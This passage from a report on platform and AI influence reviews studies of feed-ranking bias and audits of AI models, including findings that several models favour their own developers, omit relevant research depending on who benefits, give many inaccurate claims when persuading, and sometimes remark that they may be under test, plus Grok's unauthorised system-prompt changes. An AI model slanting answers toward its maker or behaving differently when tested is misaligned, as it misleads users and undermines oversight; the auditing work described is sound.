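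However, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between an individual politician's amplification and their party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose two politicians in the same party have separate audiences of 100 people without ranking, and ranking adds 100 people to each. The party's reach grows from 200 to 300 if ranking adds the same 100 people to both audiences, and to 400 if it adds a different 100 to each. So the party gap may partly reflect how much politicians' audiences overlap, which an owner is unlikely to have arranged.

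The random assignment is good evidence that ranking caused the gap, but it doesn't show why. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. They probably underestimated the effect, since people in the holdout group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared. The study predates Musk's purchase of the company by two years, so a rightward tilt on X today is not by itself evidence that he caused it.

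### Experiments that switch people's feeds

To learn whether ranking changes what people think, researchers have to change feeds and then survey the users. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Critics later questioned changes Meta made to its algorithms during the study.

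A second experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, kept the ranking but showed some of them less from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

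*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for X. The researchers paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They didn't need the company's cooperation because X offered both feeds to everyone. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

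Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification did not change. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any political attitude.

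Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them posts from conservative activists, they followed some of those activists, and they kept seeing them after it was off. The researchers tested this explanation by looking at participants' chronological feeds, which are not ranked. Conservative accounts' share of posts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher for participants who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm.

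This is good evidence that an algorithm can have lasting effects through the accounts people follow, but those effects may not fully explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but people who choose to turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways that no survey recorded.

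The experiment also tested X's algorithm as a whole, which differs from a chronological feed in many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one of these differences. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they used a language model to rerank posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Moving such posts up or down changed how people felt about the opposing party. The two experiments show that ranking on X can influence political attitudes, and that a particular ranking choice can do so within days. Neither shows that Musk made such a choice for political reasons.

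### Why no change in attitudes can still hide an effect

Three months is a short time for someone who has used Facebook for ten years. If an algorithm had its effect in the first few years, turning it off for one autumn may not undo much, and the results from X make this more plausible. The Facebook experiment also could not rule out an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations, which could matter in a close election or grow over several years.

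Experiments on individuals can also miss changes that affect everyone. For example, politicians might learn that insults spread further and start using them in speeches and interviews as well as online. If hostility towards the other party then rose from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale among users of both feeds, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem with the Meta experiments, because an algorithm also changes what people choose to post. A better test would switch the algorithm for whole towns or countries, or compare places that received it at different times.

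These reasons make hidden effects possible but are not evidence that the effects exist. The simpler explanation is that Facebook had little influence on these attitudes in 2020. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and people's minds are hard to change during a presidential campaign. In a related experiment, summarised in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), some users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but not by enough to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

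Attitudes may be the wrong outcome to measure for a claim of agenda control. Bachrach and Baratz were interested in which matters come up, and ranking plainly affects that. X's ranking changed who informed its users about politics, even if it changed no one's mind. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected but only 11% of the algorithmic ones, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%.

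### What platforms recommend to test accounts

Researchers who lack a company's cooperation, or enough volunteers, can create automated accounts and record what the platform recommends. This is a form of audit, a systematic outside check on what a platform shows. Ye and colleagues ran 120 accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024. They split the accounts into four equal groups, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, both, or nobody.

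The accounts that followed nobody got a right-leaning feed. Among the 20 accounts X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. This is a useful test of X's default, which could nevertheless reflect what was popular on the platform that month. The accounts that followed both sides got a roughly even mix.

X also recommended Musk's posts less often to left-leaning test accounts than to balanced ones. X was therefore still personalising who saw his posts, which counts against the simplest claim, that it forced them on everyone equally. The difference does not rule out a boost to his posts in every feed, because such a boost would have raised the figures for balanced accounts too.

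TikTok is a harder case because its feed depends heavily on recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 accounts a week in three states for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Most of the accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, and the researchers then recorded six days of recommendations. They kept 323 of 567 runs, losing others to internet failures and to TikTok's bot detection, which eventually ended the project. The audit appeared in *Nature* as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). PsyPost reports in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about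 7.5% more from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

The difference remained after the researchers accounted for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, but it might still reflect how long people watched. Milli and colleagues cite a report that TikTok's algorithm also predicts watch time, which outsiders cannot see. Attacks on Democrats may have held viewers' attention longer without attracting more likes, so one of the researchers, Yasir Zaki, went too far when he told PsyPost that differences in how people engage with videos could not explain the result. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Zaki's team had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube, so its methods do not always find a skew in the same direction.

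Later audits make the TikTok result look less settled. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by a language model. On American politics, their feeds drifted away from whichever side the account had favoured and towards the other. Its authors suggest that events in the country may be responsible. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found, with 25 accounts, that watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok personalise political recommendations.

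When an audit trains accounts only by watching videos, TikTok may never recognise an account as Democratic. It will then send that account a general feed, and the Republican videos there will look like deliberate exposure to the other side. Researchers should therefore check that the training worked before they interpret a difference between feeds, and repeat the audit after the election, when the supply of videos has changed.

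### Musk's reach after July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media scholars, examined whether X had begun to favour Musk's posts around the time he endorsed Donald Trump, shortly after the attempt to assassinate Trump on 13 July 2024. They looked for a structural break, a date after which a series of figures follows a new pattern. The Independent reports that they used more than 56,000 posts from Musk and from prominent accounts on both sides of American politics.

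Researchers studying engagement on X during the 2024 U.S. election found a break in mid-July. According to Graham's later summary, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than Democratic-leaning ones. The study's abstract, which Pixel Envy quotes in *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift in engagement that affected every account in the study and suggests that X had changed something.

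The date is the main weakness. An assassination attempt and Musk's endorsement that day would have drawn people to his posts even if the algorithm had not changed. Comparing his account with others controls for the general rise in political interest, but not for the increased interest in Musk himself.

Views of Musk's posts grew to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42%. Likes per view rose by about 20%. If X had pushed his posts to people who cared less about them, engagement per view would probably have fallen. The rise is rough evidence of a surge in real enthusiasm, although X could also have produced it by boosting his posts mainly among Trump supporters.

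An investigator could learn more by comparing Musk's daily reach on X with daily counts of searches for his name and news stories about him. If the searches and stories fell back in August while his views stayed high, the news would be a poor explanation for the high views. His posts from earlier, comparable moments would also show how long a burst of attention usually lasts.

### Engagement or the owner's choice

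A feed can favour one side even when nobody at the company wants it to. Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The political posts the algorithm chose expressed much more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its posts were also more hostile towards the user's political opponents. Users valued the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, even though internal tests at Twitter had found the algorithm kept people on the platform longer. If one party's supporters posted more angrily, this algorithm could favour them.

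But the owner also chose to reward engagement. Milli and colleagues reordered posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing posts from the other political side. Chronological feeds are biased too, because anyone can gain space by posting constantly. There is therefore no neutral order to compare an owner's ranking with.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Researchers can measure the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, as Huszár and Gauthier did. But to find out whether an owner favoured someone, they need to compare the ranked feed with what the same algorithm would produce without the owner's intervention, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

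According to the 2023 preprint of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Musk gained far more from Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 than any other account in the sample. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had installed code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. The measurement alone is weak evidence of a special boost. It subtracts the number of an author's posts in chronological feeds from the number in ranked ones, so a hugely popular author could score high without help. An investigator who could confirm that the code existed would have identified a mechanism for the boost.

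With access to the system, an investigator could compare the rankings of posts for which the algorithm predicted equal engagement. If Musk's posts averaged fourth place and everyone else's averaged thirtieth, something other than predicted engagement must have raised his. The investigator could then remove that adjustment and rerun the ranking. The adjustment might be a general rule, such as a preference for paying subscribers, in which case the records of who proposed it and why would matter more than the ranking.

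An owner can also exercise power by leaving a skew alone. By Lukes's standard, ignorance is no excuse when an actor could have found out, and Twitter could have known about its algorithm's advantage to right-wing parties at least from 2021, when its own researchers published their results. Keeping the algorithm after that was a choice, though not necessarily a political one, because changing it might have driven users away.

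### What carries over to AI assistants

Test accounts should work at least as well on AI assistants as on social media. A researcher can ask an assistant the same question hundreds of times from fresh accounts, varying one detail, such as the company the question mentions. The answers do not depend on whom an account follows or what other users have recently posted. The researcher must still repeat each question because an assistant can answer it differently each time, and should also test accounts with a long history if the assistant remembers past conversations.

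The distinction between engagement and intent also applies to AI assistants. A developer that trains its assistant on users' approval may unintentionally produce answers that flatter users' politics. A standing instruction to avoid a topic is deliberate, which makes it much closer to code that boosts the owner's posts. Researchers can use a trial like the one of Calder's briefing assistant to distinguish the two.

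The effect sizes measured on social media do not carry over to AI assistants. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X came from weeks of posts by other people, many of them activists whom users went on to follow. An assistant writes its own answers, usually to a question the user has chosen, so experiments on persuasion by chatbots are a better guide to their effects. An assistant also has no obvious equivalent of the follow button, so any lasting effect would have to work some other way, perhaps through stored memories or the habit of asking the same assistant.

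Researchers also can't make two of the comparisons they use on social media, because a chatbot's answer has no chronological version and its conversations have no public view counts to check for sudden changes. AI-generated search summaries are easier to study because researchers can compare them with the ordinary list of search results. An auditor could take the first 20 results for "who should pay when AI causes harm", count how many discuss developer liability, and check whether the summary mentions it. If 12 of the 20 discuss it and the summary leaves it out in 90 of 100 searches, the summary has narrowed the options more than the list did. But the search company ranks the list too, so this test would not detect the narrowing if the company had already pushed liability off the first page.

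## Whether AI models favour their makers or governments

The developer of an AI assistant chooses its training text, the answers that training rewards and its standing instructions. A government can influence these choices through laws or the text it publishes online. Auditors look for the effects by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers.

### How to run an audit

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tests whether models treat their own developers leniently, and its design illustrates most of the steps in a good audit.

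1. Choose contested questions by a rule set in advance. Finke and Casper searched two years of New York Times articles and links from the technology forum Hacker News for damaging stories about seven AI companies. With some additions by hand, they had 206.
2. Write neutral prompts and vary the wording. They used 25 templates. In one the user suspects the story is false, and in another the user suspects it is true, which guards against a result that depends on a single leading question.
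3. Ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put each of 145 questions to each model 100 times.
4. Compare several models, languages and versions, and record the dates, because developers change their models often.
5. Have someone score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Finke and Casper used AI models as judges, did not tell them who had written each answer, and found no sign that the judges favoured their own companies.
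6. State in advance what an unslanted result would look like. This is the baseline.

Because a model's answers vary, a small sample can mislead. Suppose a model mentions developer liability in four of ten answers about one company and one of ten about another. The gap is 30 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 36 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 answers about each company and the same rates, the margin falls to about 11 points. However, 100 answers to one question show only how the model handles that question, so an auditor also needs a wide range of questions.

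### What to compare the answers with

Whether an assistant appears to favour AI developers can depend on whose views it is compared with. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 100 times whether AI developers should pay for harm even when they were not negligent. It argues for liability 45 times, argues against it 35 times, and takes no side 20 times. Suppose also that 70% of the public and 45% of legal scholars favour liability.

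| Baseline | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average public opinion | 45% of answers, 70% of the public | Slanted against liability |
| Expert opinion | 45% of answers, 45% of scholars | No slant |
| Equal treatment of sides | 45 answers for, 35 against | Slanted slightly towards liability |
| The developer's published rules, which forbid taking sides | 80 answers take a side | The assistant usually breaks the rules |

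Public opinion is a poor baseline if the company has already shaped it. Expert consensus works well where evidence has settled a question, but the scholars in this hypothetical example are split on liability. Equal treatment requires someone to decide which sides count, and it would make an assistant give a falsehood as much space as a well-supported fact.

Auditors can use a developer's own rules as a baseline, which the company can't easily reject as unfair. OpenAI's rules forbid its models from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and an auditor can test whether a model does this. In its rules, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to privilege the company's interests, but also to be careful about actions that could harm its reputation. Finke and Casper reasonably see a tension between these two instructions. They found nothing from Google or Alibaba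 about conflicts of interest in their models, so this baseline isn't always available.

When testing a claim about power, auditors often do better to change only who benefits. If an assistant supports liability in 65% of answers about a rival's accident and 45% of answers about the same accident at its own developer, the auditor has found favouritism without having to decide who should be liable.

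### How models describe their own developers

Finke and Casper's measure of partiality allows for some companies having worse scandals than others and some models being more favourable to every company. In a simplified version, each answer gets a score from 0, as unfavourable to the company as possible, to 1, as favourable as possible. Suppose the Grok models made by xAI, Musk's AI company, average 0.50 on stories about xAI and 0.40 on stories about other companies, while other developers' models average 0.35 on the xAI stories and 0.40 on the rest. Grok's average is 0.10 higher on the xAI stories than on the rest, and the other models' average is 0.05 lower, so Grok's partiality is 0.10 − (−0.05), or 0.15.

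The actual results for 21 models, three from each company, were as follows.

| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

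The evidence of favouritism is very strong for the first four companies, but the effects are too small to notice by reading a single answer. On the judges' five-point scale, the effect is about 0.6 points for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI.

Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect it. It may have done so by accident, for instance by training them on text its employees wrote. Or a model that knows who made it may have developed the tendency on its own. The scores cannot distinguish between these causes. The newest models tended to be the least partial, which could mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Two Claude models sometimes remarked that the user might be testing them.

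*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour their makers by changing only the company named in a prompt. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Because a model might reasonably read the question as being about the named company, Betley and colleagues also showed models a critical tweet that merely tagged a company, then asked whether anyone would reach human-level AI with language models. The results were similar.

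Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results are a poor basis for ranking developers. Still, both studies found that Claude favoured Anthropic and that Gemini did not favour Google. Their results differ for OpenAI, probably because discussing a scandal and making a forecast are different tasks.

There is much less evidence about AI regulation, which Finke and Casper asked about in two of their 25 templates. When told that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model answered that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. But Finke and Casper chose that answer as an extreme example, and their partiality scores combine all the templates, so they don't measure partiality on regulation separately.

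The method would also fail to detect a slant shared by every developer's models. If all 21 models opposed regulating any AI company, none would appear to favour its own developer. An auditor could check for this by asking the models about liability in closely matched cases, some involving AI developers and others drug makers.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models' estimates of American salaries with official records and found a shared slant towards AI. The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.0% on average, and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. All 11 overestimated pay by more for the AI jobs than for the others. Giving a job an AI title and changing nothing else raised the estimate by about 10%, although AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. AI also appeared in about 75% of the models' lists of things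 to study, invest in or do for a living. Trabelsi and colleagues rightly don't call that figure a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear.

### Three incidents with Grok

Outsiders rarely learn why a model gives slanted answers, but three incidents in 2025 partly revealed why Grok did. Two involved its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation.

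In February, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that a change to Grok's system prompt had blocked sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, another change led Grok to post about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI admitted that this change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and called it unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks and, as The Decoder (2025) confirms, posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

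These answers are much better evidence of a mechanism than any difference in scores, because a known instruction produced them. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible. If xAI's account is right, one person, acting against company policy, changed what Grok told the public. That is still concentrated power, but it belongs to whoever can edit the prompt. Publishing the prompts makes similar changes easier to catch, but it reveals nothing about training, where a developer could produce the same slant without writing an instruction.

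In July, Grok consulted Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. His views could have entered the answer through that search, but the search doesn't establish whether anyone at xAI had told the model to look there. An investigator could block the search and see whether the answers change, then ask about subjects Musk has never posted about. Finke and Casper included a blog post about the incident among their stories. When they asked Grok 4.3 whether a user should treat xAI differently because of the incident, the model answered "No changes needed" and called it a "transient reasoning quirk".

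### Slant from the text a model learns from

Models from different countries describe political figures differently. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in as many of the UN's six official languages as each model supported. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. The more positive descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists came from American models answering in English, while those of many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders came from Chinese models answering in Chinese.

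Among American models, Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues compare models only with each other because they consider neutrality itself a political idea.

The title of their study goes beyond its evidence. They compared the models' answers by country, language and company, but did not measure what the developers believed or try to identify causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, though very different people run the three companies. Each model also scored its own descriptions, so a difference between models could come from how they describe people or from how they rate the descriptions.

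Training text can produce such differences without a developer intending them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this process for China. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language text. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.

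In an experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model from Meta on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. They then asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. In blind comparisons, nine people judged the answer in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

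The experiment is strong evidence that state media can bias a model. The memorised phrases give good reason to infer that this has happened in commercial models, but it can't be confirmed directly because their developers don't publish their full training data, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways.

The Chinese government controlled its media long before chatbots existed, so any influence of that control on chatbots probably began as a side effect. Influencing chatbots could now become a motive for controlling the media. Developers also have some responsibility, because they can filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened Russian-language text for state propaganda. They argued that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates, so unfiltered web text would pass on the official view. But filtering also gives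 developers more control over what the model learns.

Filtering would be harder in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. It also found that state media can influence a model's answers through articles the model retrieves while responding, which cleaner training data would not prevent.

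### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese law provides one mechanism that could lead AI models to favour a government. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The state coerces the companies but not their users, who either receive an answer or don't receive one.

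Pan and Xu put their questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also invented answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

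Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. This suggests that the training text was not the main cause of the gap. Lower capability and greater caution do not seem to fully explain it either, because Chinese models should then also have refused questions on 30 less sensitive topics, where the gap was much smaller.

These comparisons make the law a likely cause, though Pan and Xu say they haven't proved it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. A stronger test would compare versions of one model from before and after a change in the rules.

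Refusals can also have innocent causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were models saying they didn't know the person. Claude and GPT also refused more often in Chinese, so a difference between languages is not by itself evidence of Chinese government influence. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the refusals stop, politics is a more likely reason for them than safety.

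### What an answer leaves out

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but an omission is much harder to detect because every sentence in the answer may be true. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it replied that the government manages the internet according to law, but it did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites.

Counting refusals misses answers that censor without refusing, and these may be becoming more important. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models answering in Chinese often sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help instead of refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images. An audit that counted only refusals could therefore report a fall in censorship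 even if users learned no more than before.

Paired questions can reveal an omission if both versions should get the same answer. *Value Leakage* gives a clear example. A user with an interesting job has an offer of better-paid but duller work elsewhere, and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape dull jobs into better ones, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. As Betley and colleagues point out, the research is the same whoever makes the offer. A user who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that a paper was missing.

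Other pairs are less exact. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the comments DeepSeek's R1 model gave on 646 sensitive topics when asked about them first as social issues "in China" and then without naming a country. The comparison helps find topics that the model avoids only when they concern China. But a good answer about China should differ from a general one, so an auditor can't count every point missing from the China answer as suppression.

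Comparing languages has the same weakness when laws or local facts differ, but it works well for events that a good answer should describe the same way in any language. The auditor should list the essential facts before reading the answers. Pan and Xu, for example, required a correct answer about Gao Yu to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. If an answer in English includes the arrest and one in Chinese leaves it out, the auditor can ask about the arrest directly in Chinese. If the model then describes it correctly, missing information did not cause the omission, though a pattern learned from censored text still could have.

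None of these comparisons will find a fact that a model omits in every language and every version of the question. To find such omissions, the auditor needs a list of relevant facts from outside the models, drawn up by people who disagree with each other. A short answer has to leave out most facts, so the auditor should look for omissions that regularly help the same actor.

### Whether test answers match ordinary conversation

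Many studies of political bias give models multiple-choice questionnaires designed for people. Buyl and colleagues asked for open descriptions instead, arguing that questionnaire answers can depend on question wording and option order, and that users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between political statements. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences, acknowledges a similar problem with its own short questions, which include no personal context.

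A questionnaire score is weak evidence of what users read, because a model may favour one party whenever it has to choose but never mention either in ordinary conversations. Forced choices are still useful for finding possible slants, which auditors can then look for in more natural settings.

Some slants persist in those settings. Waight and colleagues found the same difference between Chinese and English answers using prompts from real users. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate real use with more than 2,000 questions from users with different profiles. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and culture, while DeepSeek was more balanced. These results may partly reflect which brands are most popular, so they are weaker evidence of favouritism than results from a test that changes only a name.

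Even tests that use open questions can mismeasure the bias the public encounters, because researchers usually reach models through a programming interface, without the system prompt that the public version uses. In a test where a model's estimate would decide whether a user gave money to a good cause, Betley and colleagues found that adding the prompt from Anthropic's consumer app often greatly reduced the bias. A system prompt could also add bias, as Grok's did. Pan and Xu saw whole conversations disappear in a consumer app. Auditors should therefore repeat their main tests in the app that the public uses.

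Evaluators should also weight each slant by how often users encounter it, before asking whether the answers change anyone's mind. Suppose an assistant has a 30-point slant when users ask directly about developer liability, which happens in 1% of conversations about AI policy. It also has a 5-point slant when it summarises news, which happens in 60% of those conversations. Averaged over all the conversations, the first slant is 0.3 points and the second is 3 points. The smaller slant contributes ten times as much to the average, but a questionnaire would probably detect only the larger one.

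## Whether AI changes what people believe and want

An audit can show that an assistant plays down developer liability, but not that anyone thinks differently as a result. To support a claim of perception shaping, an investigator also needs evidence about the people who read the answers, and should distinguish four effects. If voters discuss liability with a slanted assistant, their support for it may fall straight after the conversation, which is immediate attitude change and the only effect most experiments measure. Their support may still be lower months later, which is persistence. They may decline to sign a petition they would otherwise have signed, which is a change in behaviour. Or they may stop caring whether injured people get compensation, which is a change in what they want.

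### What one conversation does

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models. They told each model which position to argue for. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved people's ratings an average of 9.4 points toward the position the model argued for, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

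How developers trained a model mattered more than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, shifted people's views by 8.6 and 11.8 points. The researchers predicted that using 100 times as much computing power would add about as much as this 3.2-point difference. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

These results suggest that persuasive AI could concentrate power if leading developers keep the best training methods to themselves. But the researchers also trained a small open model, which can run on a laptop, to be as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. If persuasive models are that easy to make, a large company's main advantage may be the number of people who already talk to its assistant.

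The most effective instruction for persuasion was to supply facts and evidence. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims overall, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

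In a *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could change people's views of political candidates, with experiments in three countries. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the American experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted for about six minutes with a model that supported one of the presidential candidates, and that shifts reached almost four points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shifts at two to three points, with the largest among people who had opposed the candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

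In these experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade. According to Nature Asia, the effect in a real campaign is uncertain because Lin's participants knew the AI would try to change their minds. Few people also argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes without being paid. The results are good evidence that a company could change opinions this way, but they don't show that any company does.

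### Suggestions that arrive while people write

Influence can be harder to notice when the AI is only helping someone write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

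Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The same kind of suggestions had less effect when people read them as ordinary text. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 (about 12 points on a 100-point scale), even among people who did not accept the suggested text. However, a news aggregator's summary is a weak source for this figure.

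One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the suggested ones. This resembles agenda control on a very small scale, since the suggestions affect which points the writer considers. An investigator could look for it by counting the arguments in essays written with and without the assistant, as well as asking the writers for their final opinions.

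In Williams-Ceci's experiments, warning people about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most economists, and ChatGPT was less persuasive when they had heard that it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning helped. The difference could be because people arguing with a chatbot can see that it is making a case, while people who accept a suggested half-sentence may remember the thought as their own. However, the experiments also covered different topics and used different warnings.

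### How much of the change lasts

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The AI models were more persuasive than every group, largely because they could produce so much information so quickly. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

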